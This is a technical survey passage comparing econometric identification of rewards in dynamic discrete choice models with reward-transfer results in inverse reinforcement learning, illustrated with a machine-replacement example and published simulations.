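### A machine that stays new for longer

The better maintenance that keeps half of the new machines new shows what happens when the condition fails. Let D be V(old) − V(new) in the new environment. With the true rewards, the advantage of keeping over replacing is 2 + 0.45D for a new machine and 2 + 0.9D for an old one. Replacing an old machine costs 1 more than replacing a new one, so the soft Bellman equation gives

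D = −1 + log(1 + exp(2 + 0.9D)) − log(1 + exp(2 + 0.45D)).

The solution is D = −1.49. The advantages are then 1.33 and 0.66, and the owner replaces 21 per cent of new machines and 34 per cent of old ones.

Under the normalized rewards, keeping earns 1.1 and replacing earns 0 at either age. In the equation, the constant −1 disappears and 2 becomes 1.1, so D = 0 and the predicted replacement rate stays at 25 per cent. Because the normalized rewards are the same at both ages, a machine that stays new for longer is worth no more.

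The normalization raised the rewards for replacing by 2 and 3. Under the new transitions, the first row of the matrix A_keep is (1.45, −0.45), so the reward for keeping a new machine would have to rise by 1.45 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = 1.55 for behaviour to stay the same. The normalization raised it by only 1.1, so the prediction is wrong.

### When the prediction is certain, nothing changes

If the condition holds and only the environment has changed, the rewards and A_a are the same as before, so b_a = r_a − A_a r_J is too. Because b_a determines the choice probabilities, the decision maker behaves exactly as before. An observer with data from one environment and no restrictions on the reward can therefore be sure of the response to new transitions only when there is no response, and in that case a copied policy would do equally well.

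Such changes exist, but they are peculiar. Suppose the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and in each period the machine keeps its current age with probability 10/19 whatever the owner does, and otherwise follows its original transition probabilities. Then I − β̃P̃_a is half of I − βP_a for both actions, and the half cancels in A_a. The owner is more patient, but the machine's age changes less often, and the replacement rate is still 25 per cent. If the discount factor stays at 0.9, no other transition probabilities for this machine leave A_keep unchanged.

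For a reward to be more useful than a copied policy, the observer needs a restriction on the reward or data from a second environment. The same difference between environments that makes the second one informative also prevents transfer from the first alone. For example, better maintenance raises b_keep for a new machine by 0.45 times the extra cost of replacing an old machine instead of a new one. An observer who sees both environments can divide the rise by 0.45 to find that extra cost, but one who sees only the original environment cannot predict the rise without knowing the extra cost. A larger coefficient makes the second environment more informative and means that predictions made without it can be further off.

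### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse and colleagues brought a general version of the economists' question to machine learning. They treat a data source as a function f of the reward, such as the policy that the reward produces, and a use of the reward as another function g, such as the best policy in some environment. Ambiguity in the data does not affect the use if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. If g is the behaviour after a reform, this condition is the economists' definition of an identified counterfactual.

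The framework also covers data other than choices. The table gives some of the results for a fixed environment.

| Data, in unlimited amounts | What remains unknown about the reward | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choices | a potential | yes |
| All the optimal actions in each state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | only rewards for impossible transitions | yes |
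| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | at least the scale of the reward | not always, if transitions are random |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones under the noise model that Skalse and colleagues assume. In that model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, but an agent facing random outcomes also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

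In their analysis of transfer, they let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. Softmax choices then leave a second ambiguity besides the potential, because a change to the reward that averages to zero over the observed transitions has no effect on behaviour. They prove that this freedom is enough to give the learned reward any average value in a new environment, for every state and action whose transitions differ there. Even knowing every Q-value in the original environment would not guarantee that the learned reward transfers.

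In the original environment, a new machine that the owner keeps always becomes old, so nobody sees what the owner would earn if it stayed new. A learned reward could assign −200 to that outcome and still fit the data. Under better maintenance, the average reward for keeping a new machine would then be −100, and the owner would seem to prefer replacing nearly every new machine.

Economists exclude this case by writing the reward as r(s,a), so the owner earns the same from keeping a machine whether or not it ages. The Q-values then determine the reward, and knowing them would guarantee transfer. The obstacle to transfer in the economists' setting is the potential, averaged over the old transitions. The severity of the 2023 theorem therefore depends on which variables the reward function may take as inputs, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

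### Transfer to every nearby environment

An engineer seldom knows the new transitions exactly, and may want a reward that works for all transitions close to the original ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that this requires knowing the reward up to an added constant, if the reward also has to work under any limits on risky behaviour. They showed that any set of transitions close to the original ones, however small the allowed difference, includes two environments for which only the true reward and its constant shifts give the right behaviour in both. Data from a single environment never determine the reward this precisely if it may be any function of state and action and there is more than one state.

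They also give a remedy, which is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Economists would call this a functional form assumption. If no combination of the features equals a potential-based change (or, where there are safety limits, a mixture of such a change and the safety costs), the data identify the reward exactly. A computer can check this condition by comparing the ranks of a few matrices.

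A functional form can pass the check and still be wrong. For the new-or-old machine, Rust's restrictions amount to two features, one for keeping an old machine and one for replacing a machine of either age. They pass the check and produce a unique reward with a constant replacement cost of 1.1. But the true replacement cost varies with age, which no combination of the two features can express, so this reward wrongly predicts a replacement rate of 25 per cent under better maintenance.

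### From yes or no to how much

All these conditions assume that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. With limited data, an observer can at best find a reward under which the observed behaviour is nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which such a reward fails badly when transferred, even though the rank condition holds.

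An agent moves between two states, earning 1 in one and nothing in the other. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the unrewarded state slightly raises the chance of staying there. These two environments satisfy the rank condition however small that effect is. Yet a reward with the opposite sign fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly. If the effect is five percentage points and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent avoids that action 51 per cent of the time under the true reward and 49 per cent under the reversed one. An observer would need nearly 2,000 visits to the unrewarded state before the gap exceeded two standard errors. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to leave the rewarded state, it does so 34 per cent of the time under the true reward and 64 per cent under the reversed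 one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles to measure how far apart two shaping subspaces are. Principal angles generalize the angle between two lines or planes. The smallest principal angle between two shaping subspaces is always zero, because both contain the constants. The next one, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. The largest, θ_max, is zero only if the subspaces are equal, and this equality is the economists' condition.

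A reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, an agent that optimizes it loses at most ε as measured by the true reward. Two theorems bound this loss.

- If two observed experts are both within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every environment, with ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)].
- If there is only one expert, the loss in a new environment is at most (2/η) times the larger of 2ε̂/σ and R² sin²θ_max, where R is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration.

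The constants η and σ describe how strongly the entropy bonus ties rewards to behaviour. With unlimited data, ε̂ and the first bound fall to zero, but the second bound does not because its θ_max term remains.

With only two states, θ₂ and θ_max are the same angle, so the new-or-old machine example shows both effects. The table varies the share of new machines that stay new when kept. The loss is for an agent that starts with a new machine and optimizes the normalized reward. The last column is 1/sin²(θ₂/2), the factor by which the angle multiplies the error when an observer sees both environments.

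| Share that stay new | Angle | True replacement rates (new, old) | Loss from using the normalized reward | Error multiplier with both environments observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1° | 25%, 26% | 0.0007 | 13,600 |
| 50% | 12° | 21%, 34% | 0.12 | 86 |
| 100% | 32° | 12%, 58% | 0.64 | 13 |

From the top row to the bottom, transfer from the original environment alone gets worse, while the second environment becomes more informative. The loss grows roughly in proportion to the squared sine of the angle, as in the second theorem. In the middle row, the replacement rate that the normalized reward predicts for old machines is off by nine percentage points, which an economist would regard as wrong. An engineer might still accept an agent that used this reward, because it would lose only about 0.012 per period.

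The bounds are too loose to use as forecasts. For the entropy bonus, the first bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than the scale of the taste shocks, that factor alone is about 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and note that a bonus based on Tsallis entropy avoids the exponential growth.

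They also provide an algorithm that repeatedly finds the best policy for the current reward in each environment, compares that policy's behaviour with the expert's, and adjusts the reward to narrow the gaps. The number of demonstrations needed from each expert grows with 1/ε̂². They tested the algorithm on a grid in which one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle between the two environments. The learned reward then came closer to the true one and did better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the agent's controls switched.

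### Choosing where to watch the expert

If angles between environments matter this much, an observer who can choose the environments should choose them with transfer in mind. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show how to choose them from a fixed list in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Amin and Singh had studied the same choice for experts who reveal their whole policy, but in the 2026 paper the observer sees only a few trajectories at a time.

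The method first observes the expert in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how sensitive each environment's best policy is to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and observes the expert where that sensitivity is greatest. Potentials do not contribute to this sensitivity because they do not affect behaviour.

After n rounds with m trajectories each, the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(nm), at a rate that does not depend on the number of listed environments. The other is a bias that more observation in those environments cannot reduce. The bias vanishes if the listed environments together reveal every part of the reward that matters in the new one. This is the finite-horizon version of the intersection condition, which expresses the same requirement in terms of what the listed environments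 leave hidden.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. They gave each method 100 trajectories, then tested it in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two lists of environments, one in which all pairs differed to a similar degree and one in which some pairs differed much more than others.

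| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first pass | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows support the earlier argument about copying. A reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a copy of the expert's policy. In a separate test, where all ten environments had the same shaping subspace, every method, including copying, performed about equally well.

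In a second experiment, the observer chose among 100 mazes, some of which had no route to any goal. By choosing actively, the observer needed 20 trajectories to do as well as with 100 spread evenly, and it often picked the unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all reachable cells are equally good.

### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

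Most engineers cannot choose their environments. They have demonstrations from one environment, some data on how another works, and a convention for picking one reward. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fix the average reward of a reference policy in every state, as van der Laan and colleagues do, and examine how errors in the estimated reward affect the policy in the new environment.

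The obvious procedure has two steps. The first is to solve a Bellman equation in the old environment for a function q₁. If the reward of a reference action is set to zero, the reward of any action is its q₁ minus the reference action's q₁. The second step is to insert this reward into the soft Bellman equation of the new environment. Any error in solving the first equation carries over into the second.

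Hao and colleagues instead solve both equations at once. Their minimax estimator looks for value functions that keep violations of the two equations small even when an adversary picks the weights on those violations. Near the solution, this has the same effect as correcting the second equation by the change in reward implied by the remaining error in the first. Suppose that the estimate of q₁ for keeping a new machine is 0.2 too high. The two-step procedure then puts the reward for keeping it at 1.3 instead of the normalized 1.1. In the joint procedure, the first equation has a residual of −0.2 at that point, and the correction brings the reward back to 1.1. Neither procedure removes errors in the estimated transitions.

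Hao and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the value lost by using the estimated policy instead of the best one. The bound on the squared error of the estimated values shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the bound on regret shrinks with the fourth root, so halving the regret bound takes 16 times as much data. Villin and colleagues' rate is much faster, but they assume a reward that is linear in known features and a learner that can solve each environment. Hao and colleagues instead estimate the transitions from data, and they need demonstrations that cover the states the new policy will visit. They do not claim that the joint procedure performs better in every sample.

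The comparison used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight treatment combinations. The old and new environments differed in how patients responded, in the discount factor and in the weight on the entropy bonus. The results below are for 2,500 demonstrated episodes and 25,000 episodes from the new environment.

| Entropy weight in the new environment | Squared error of state values: two steps | Squared error of state values: joint | Regret: two steps | Regret: joint |
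|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint procedure cuts the error in the estimated values by a factor of about 8 to 12 but lowers regret by only 1 to 4 per cent, so it would be more useful for predicting how well patients will do than for choosing a treatment policy.

Both procedures estimate the reward selected by the normalization, and Hao and colleagues say they do not try to resolve the ambiguity of rewards. In the sepsis study, the reference action is giving no treatment. If going untreated is worse for some patients than for others, setting the reward for no treatment to zero in every state is a substantive assumption. For the new-or-old machine with replacement rewards set to zero, either procedure would converge on the wrong replacement rate under better maintenance, 25 per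 cent, and more data would not correct it. The regret bound would not reveal this error because it measures regret using the normalized reward.

Researchers can use the economists' criterion to detect the problem before attempting a transfer, because it requires only the two sets of transitions and the discount factors, which they must know or estimate anyway. The criterion also shows that the change in the entropy weight is harmless by itself, since a known change in the distribution of the taste shocks does not prevent identification. The changes in patients' responses and in the discount factor make the choice of normalization matter.

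### Regret is not welfare

After the environment changes, machine learning researchers use regret, which compares two policies in the new environment, while economists use a welfare measure that compares the decision maker's value before and after the change. In the example where a new machine that is kept stays new half the time, the normalized reward looks very different under the two measures.

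| Effect of better maintenance | True reward | Normalized reward |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replaced (new, old) | 21%, 34% | 25%, 25% |
| Gain in value for the owner of a new machine | 1.78 | 0 |
| Loss to an agent that optimizes this reward | 0 | 0.12 |

A manager who wants software to run the machines could accept a loss of 0.12, but one deciding whether to pay 1 for better maintenance would turn down a good offer, because the maintenance is worth zero under the normalized reward.

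If only the transitions change, a reward known up to a constant is enough to predict both behaviour and the gain in welfare, because the constant adds the same amount to the value before and after. If the discount factor changes too, the constant adds different amounts, so behaviour is still predictable but the gain in welfare is not. The machine learning theorems on transfer cover only behaviour and regret, so they do not draw this distinction.

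The reward transfer results also cover fewer kinds of change than the econometric results. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, Villin and colleagues, and Hao and colleagues keep the reward fixed and vary the transitions, the discount factor, the entropy weight or the safety limits. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also give exact identification conditions for subsidies, proportional changes in cost, and added or removed actions. Van der Laan and colleagues have begun to connect the two literatures, with confidence intervals for the value a decision maker would attain after losing some of the available actions.

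The economists' criterion is binary. It fails both when one in 20 kept machines stays new, where the error hardly matters, and when all of them do. The principal angle distinguishes the two cases, and an economist could compute it from the same transition matrices. It would need some adapting first, because it weights errors equally across all states and actions, including those that never occur under the policy being studied.

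## 2016 to 2026: the two literatures begin to use each other's methods

The theorems on reward transfer and the economists' counterfactual criterion developed separately, although both use the same transition matrices. Researchers in each field have more often adopted the other's methods for estimating rewards. Each of these methods needs an assumption that selects a single reward, and in most cases that assumption came from econometrics.

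### Who credits whom

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, write that Cao and colleagues "rediscovered" Magnac and Thesmar's identification condition for inverse reinforcement learning. That description is accurate for the algebra, although Cao and colleagues also covered the infinite horizon. They cited economists, including Lucas and Sargent, on other points.

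More recent work credits both fields. Kang attributes the theorem on potentials to both papers. Rawat and Rust list four works that showed that behaviour does not determine the reward, three from econometrics (Hotz and Miller, Rust, and Magnac and Thesmar) and one from machine learning (Ng and colleagues). But they also note that Pitombeira-Neto and co-authors independently rederived the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks as late as 2024.

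### Choice probabilities instead of repeated solution

The first method that one field borrowed from the other saved computing time. Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has an outer loop that tries different reward parameters and an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial. Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 algorithm has the same two loops. It adjusts the feature weights until the model's feature totals match the demonstrator's, and Rawat and Rust point out that the gap between those totals is also the gradient of the log-likelihood. Matching features and maximizing the likelihood are therefore the same calculation. In 2021, Navyata Sanghvi and co-authors described the optimization problem that the methods of both fields share.

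Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to avoid the inner loop, which solves the agent's decision problem again for each candidate reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observed choice probabilities can be used to estimate how often each feature will occur after each action. Mohit Sharma, Kris Kitani and Joachim Groeger brought this method to inverse reinforcement learning.

The new-or-old machine shows how it works under Rust's restrictions, with a cost RC for any replacement and a cost c for keeping an old machine. The owner replaces a quarter of machines at either age. Keeping the machine now instead of replacing it avoids one replacement and leaves the expected number of later ones unchanged. It also raises the discounted number of times that the owner will run an old machine, by 0.675 if the machine is new and by 1.675 if it is old. The log odds of keeping are 1.1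 at both ages, so

RC − 0.675c = 1.1 and RC − 1.675c = 1.1.

The solution is RC = 1.1 and c = 0, as before, and nobody had to solve the soft Bellman equation. (In general, the expected future shocks add a known term to each equation. Here the term is zero because the owner behaves the same way at both ages.)

The shortcut does not change what is identified, but it adds noise, because errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over to the estimated reward. Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 that repeating the procedure with updated probabilities gives the same estimate as the nested method if it converges.

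### Anchor actions and neural networks

The reference action crossed over in 2020 with Deep PQR, a method by Sinong Geng and co-authors that recovers rewards with neural networks. They called the reference action an anchor action and assumed that its reward is known in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes the steps. The method first estimates the policy, for example with Fu and colleagues' adversarial method, and discards the reward that came with it. It then solves

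Q_J = r_J + βP_J(Q_J − log π_J)

for the value of the anchor action J, and obtains the other rewards from the Bellman equation. Since Q_J − log π_J equals V, this is the matrix formula from econometrics, with regression in place of matrix inversion.

The regression uses only the steps at which the demonstrator took the anchor action, so it is inaccurate when that action is rare. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes an alternative, GenPQR, which learns from all actions and allows the more general condition on average rewards discussed earlier. The table compares the two methods on simulated data, using the same estimated policy for both.

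| Demonstrations | Steps with the anchor action | Squared error, Deep PQR | Squared error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 2,500 demonstrations and 40 possible actions, Deep PQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In the 20-action experiment described earlier, 5,000 trajectories of separate outcome data reduced the error to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action alone and 2.25 for Deep PQR. With only 100 trajectories, the extra data made no clear difference.

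In all these simulations the anchor action's true reward was zero, so the comparison measures how well each method estimates the selected reward. It does not show what happens when the anchor's true reward is something else.

The paper's error bound also shows that any such method will estimate rewards less accurately when some choices are very rare. The reward depends on the logarithm of each choice probability, and a small error in a probability near zero becomes a large error in its logarithm. One example is the probability that Harold Zurcher replaces a nearly new engine, which he never did.

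### Learning without a transition model

Economists have also adopted methods from reinforcement learning. Hotz and Miller's method needs the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when the state has many variables. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt avoided estimating them by using temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimated value of a state using the state that followed it in the data. Rawat and Rust describe the resulting estimator as a version of Hotz and Miller's that uses recorded transitions directly. It still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Adusumilli and Eckardt note that it is less precise than the older methods when the researcher knows the form of the transition probabilities, but can do better when a realistic model of them would need many parameters.

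Kang and colleagues wanted to drop the assumption about features as well. Their method, which they later called GLADIUS, fits a neural network for Q using both the likelihood of the observed choices and the error in the Bellman equation. The likelihood determines the differences between Q-values in each state, and the Bellman error determines their level, given an anchor action whose reward is known.

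The second criterion is hard to calculate from recorded data. Suppose the owner in the good-or-worn machine example keeps a machine in good condition. The next state is worth 13.54 or 11.89, with equal probability. Each record contains only one of these outcomes, so even the correct Q-value appears to be 0.74 too high or too low, and the average squared error is 0.55 when it should be zero. Minimizing this error would bias the estimates toward values that differ too little between good and worn machines, and Kang shows that more data would not remove the bias. GLADIUS trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state and uses it to subtract the error due to chance.

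Kang and colleagues proved that the training procedure converges to the correct Q function. The remaining error is the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training steps, and a statistical term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations. By their account, earlier guarantees of this kind required linear rewards or a value function that always rises or always falls with the state. They describe a 2023 method by Zeng and co-authors as a cautious version of Hotz and Miller's estimator, and say that the method is proven to converge to the best solution only when rewards are linear. In simulations based on Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods.

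The two criteria also explain why imitation is easier than reward recovery. Imitation requires only the likelihood, while recovering the reward also requires the Bellman equation and the anchor action.

### An exit option in an adversarial method

Fu and colleagues' adversarial method learns a function f that equals log π when training succeeds. Kang points out that this is the same information that Hotz and Miller obtained from choice probabilities. Splitting f into a reward g and a potential h requires a further assumption, and Fu and colleagues assumed that the reward does not depend on the action. That assumption would suit readers of a serialized novel poorly, because they may have to pay to read the next chapter but not to stop.

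Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang (2026) instead used the option to stop reading, as Rawat and Rust report. Quitting earns zero, and it leads to an absorbing state where the potential is also zero. For quitting, the equation f = g + βh(s′) − h(s) therefore reduces to

h(s) = −log π(quit|s).

The econometric formula for V uses quitting as the reference action. Because nothing comes after quitting, the formula needs no matrix inverse, and V can be calculated directly from the quitting rate. Substituting V then gives the reward for reading.

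For example, suppose that 20 per cent of readers quit before chapter 1 and 10 per cent before chapter 2, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Then h is 1.61 at chapter 1 and 2.30 at chapter 2. The reward for reading chapter 1 is

log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.69.

At its current price, readers would rather not read this chapter for its own sake, but most read it to reach the next one. An analyst who ignored the value of reaching the next chapter would have estimated a reward of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

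Magnac and Thesmar had warned that an absorbing state is not enough, because the reward for entering it may vary. Here, quitting may be more attractive at some points than at others, perhaps because a rival novel has just appeared. If quitting before chapter 2 were really worth 1, the true reward for reading chapter 1 would be −1.59. The quitting rates would be the same, so an analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

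Lee and co-authors used the text of each episode as the state and allowed for lasting, unrecorded differences between readers. They then simulated pricing policies, such as letting readers wait for free access. They found that free access helps readers with the highest willingness to pay get through weaker episodes, and can increase their later purchases. Revenue rises if the publisher charges for the most engaging episodes and leaves weaker ones free.

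### Confidence intervals for rewards and policy values

Once an assumption determines which quantity to estimate, researchers still need to measure how precise the estimate is. Classical econometric methods provide confidence intervals, but these are valid only if the researcher has chosen the right form for the reward. Flexible machine learning methods don't require that choice, but they smooth the data to prevent overfitting, which introduces a bias that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for. Van der Laan and colleagues correct for this bias with debiased machine learning, a technique from statistics and econometrics.

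In a single-period example with log π as the reward, the value of always replacing the machine is log π(replace). Suppose the true probability is 25 per cent but a smoothed estimate gives 20 per cent. The direct estimate of the value is log 0.20 = −1.61, while the true value is log 0.25 = −1.39. The correction is the observed replacement frequency divided by the estimated probability, minus one. In a large sample it is 0.25/0.20 − 1 = 0.25, which raises the estimate to −1.36. The error falls from 0.22 to 0.03 because the remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the original error.

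Counting replacements would work just as well here, but not when thousands of states each occur once. The correction still works in that case because it averages over all the states. With many periods, a second correction, which already existed for problems with observed rewards, removes errors in the estimated future values. The first correction is new and is needed because the reward itself is estimated from choices.

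Van der Laan and colleagues simulated a problem with two continuous state variables and four actions, 300 times for each sample size. They estimated both the value of a fixed policy and the value that a softmax decision maker would attain after adapting to a changed choice problem.

| Target | Trajectories | Bias without correction | Bias with correction | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
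| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Adapted policy | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Adapted policy | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Adapted policy | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

For the fixed policy, the uncorrected bias increased with sample size over this range. The corrected intervals were somewhat too narrow in most of the smaller samples.

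They then returned to two classic economic studies. The first, by Donna Gilleskie, examined how employed people decide each day of an illness whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Van der Laan and colleagues reconstructed 731 illnesses from a 1987 survey and predicted what would happen if nobody could see a doctor during the first three days. This prediction does not depend on a reference reward, because the change removes an action. The table also includes the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness. That estimate does depend on a reference reward, because it assumes that the reward for working without seeing a doctor is always zero. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

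| Assumed discount factor | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in discounted number of doctor visits | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.232 |
| Change in policy value | 0.383 | 0.379 | 0.409 |
| Reward for staying at home | 0.18 [−0.08, 0.43] | 0.46 [0.15, 0.77] | 0.86 [0.35, 1.37] |

The predicted fall in visits hardly depends on the discount factor, but the estimated reward does. The reward estimated at a discount factor of 0.99 lies well outside the interval calculated at 0.90. Each interval reflects only sampling error under one set of assumptions, not uncertainty about the assumptions.

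This measure of value leaves out the taste shocks, which are part of what people gain from having a choice, so the second row does not mean that patients gain from losing access to doctors. In the new-or-old machine example, if an owner with a new machine loses the option to replace it, the value without shocks rises from −11.75 to −9 because the owner no longer pays for replacements. With shocks included, the value falls from −6.13 to −9. Removing an option can never benefit a decision maker in this model when the shocks are included.

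The second study was Hotz and Miller's own study of contraception. The reconstructed data follow 2,104 couples who chose each year between no contraception, a temporary method and sterilization. If sterilization were unavailable, the predicted discounted number of births would change by only −0.004 (interval −0.019 to 0.011) at a discount factor of 0.95. Most couples who would have chosen sterilization would use a temporary method instead.

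### Why scale does not remove the ambiguity

More demonstrations only make the estimates of the choice probabilities more precise. If a researcher wrongly sets the replacement reward of the new-or-old machine to zero, extra data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong running cost.

Larger models can make the problem worse. Rust's cost function had so few parameters that it excluded most potentials. A neural network that can represent any reward can also represent log π and every other reward that fits the training data, so the data alone don't identify the true one. Deep PQR and GLADIUS use flexible networks, so both need an anchor action.

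Rawat and Rust add that methods without a transition model still depend on assumptions. Using recorded transitions in place of the decision maker's expectations requires those expectations to have been correct. These methods also cannot predict behaviour under new transitions without a model of the new environment. Rawat and Rust warn that a structural model can fail in the same way as plain imitation if the reward is wrongly identified. For example, a self-driving car might do well in the city where its training data came from and badly on rural roads.

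They are still optimistic about models whose identifying assumptions are approximately right. Their best evidence comes from field experiments. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin in 2006, and Lee and co-authors in 2026, estimated models on a control group and accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior.

How well this tests the identifying assumption depends on the treatment. Todd and Wolpin's experiment was a school subsidy in Mexico. By Kalouptsidi and colleagues' criterion, once the value of money to the family is identified, the predicted response to a subsidy of known size is the same under every reference reward. An accurate prediction therefore supports the rest of the model but cannot confirm the reference reward. A treatment that changed the transitions would be a stricter test.

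## Econometric tools that reward learning seldom uses

The methods that crossed between the fields all use an assumption to select a single reward. Economists also have tools for cases where nobody can defend such an assumption, or where the assumptions about shocks, people or beliefs may be wrong. Machine learning researchers have studied most of the same problems, but usually with different aims.

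### Bounds on a prediction

Suppose a researcher wants to predict what the owner of the new-or-old machine will do under better maintenance, which keeps half of the new machines new. The researcher does not know d, the extra cost of replacing an old machine rather than a new one. From the matrix form, b_keep under better maintenance is 1.1 + 0.45d for a new machine and 1.1 for an old one. Each value of d gives one prediction, and assumed bounds on d give a range of predictions.

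| Assumption about d | New machines replaced | Old machines replaced | Gain in value for the owner of a new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% | −13.9 or more |
| Replacement cost does not fall with age (d ≥ 0) | 0–25% | 25–100% | 0 or more |
| d is between 0 and 2 | 17–25% | 25–44% | 0 to 3.8 |
| d = 1 (true) | 21% | 34% | 1.8 |

The assumption in the second row is mild, but it is enough to determine the direction of the effect. The owner will replace no more new machines than before, and no fewer old ones. The third row would follow if replacement cost depended on age only through scrap value, and scrap dealers never paid more than 2 for a machine. A manager who can buy the better maintenance for 1 still cannot tell whether it is worth the price, but now knows that it is if d is at least 0.58.

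Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, turn this calculation into a general method. They look for the largest and smallest values of an outcome, such as average welfare, among all combinations of rewards and new choice probabilities that meet three conditions:

- The rewards fit the observed choices, so r_a = A_a r_J + b_a.
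- The rewards satisfy the researcher's assumptions, which may be equalities or inequalities.
- The new choice probabilities are the ones those rewards would produce after the policy.

If the outcome is a single number that varies continuously with the rewards, its possible values form an interval, so one minimization and one maximization are enough to find that interval.

They also show how to calculate the dimension of the set of possible predictions. When only the transitions change and the reward is unrestricted, their formula reduces to the rank of the matrix formed by stacking A_a − Ã_a over the actions. This matrix must be zero for the prediction to be certain. For the machine, its rank is 1, so the possible pairs of replacement rates lie on a curve, and each rate for new machines goes with exactly one rate for old ones.

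Researchers can also use inequalities to rule out a bad normalization. In one example, a firm earns 2 per period before fixed costs when demand is low and 4 when it is high. The true fixed cost is 0.5, the entry cost 5 and the scrap value 4.5. Setting the scrap value to zero would imply an entry cost of 0.5 and a fixed cost of 0.95. Entry would then pay for itself within one period even when demand is low. A researcher who is sure that entry never pays off so quickly can reject the zero scrap value, even though it fits the firm's choices perfectly.

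### Which export subsidy works best?

Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied the method to a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared three ways to subsidize exporters. Das, Roberts and Tybout set scrap values to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs never vary. They found that subsidizing export revenue raised exports most per peso spent, followed by subsidizing fixed costs and then entry costs. The new analysis uses data on 64 Colombian knitwear producers from 1981 to 1991. The table gives the estimated long-run gain in export revenue per peso of subsidy, with assumptions added from left to right.

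| Subsidy | Entry and fixed costs are not negative | Also, profits rise with demand, and entry pays off eventually but not at once | Also, the scrap value is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed costs | 11.6–17.1 | 11.7–13.3 | 11.9–12.6 |
| Entry costs | 6.1–13.2 | 7.9–12.9 | 8.9–9.4 |

The return on the revenue subsidy is a single number because the policy changes a known quantity by a known amount. The middle column shows that this subsidy does best, but the full original ranking appears only when the scrap value is constant. If firms recovered more on leaving when their export revenue was low, an entry subsidy would encourage weak exporters to come and go while strong ones stayed, making the entry subsidy more effective. The original ranking therefore depends on an assumption about scrap values that cannot be tested with the choice data.

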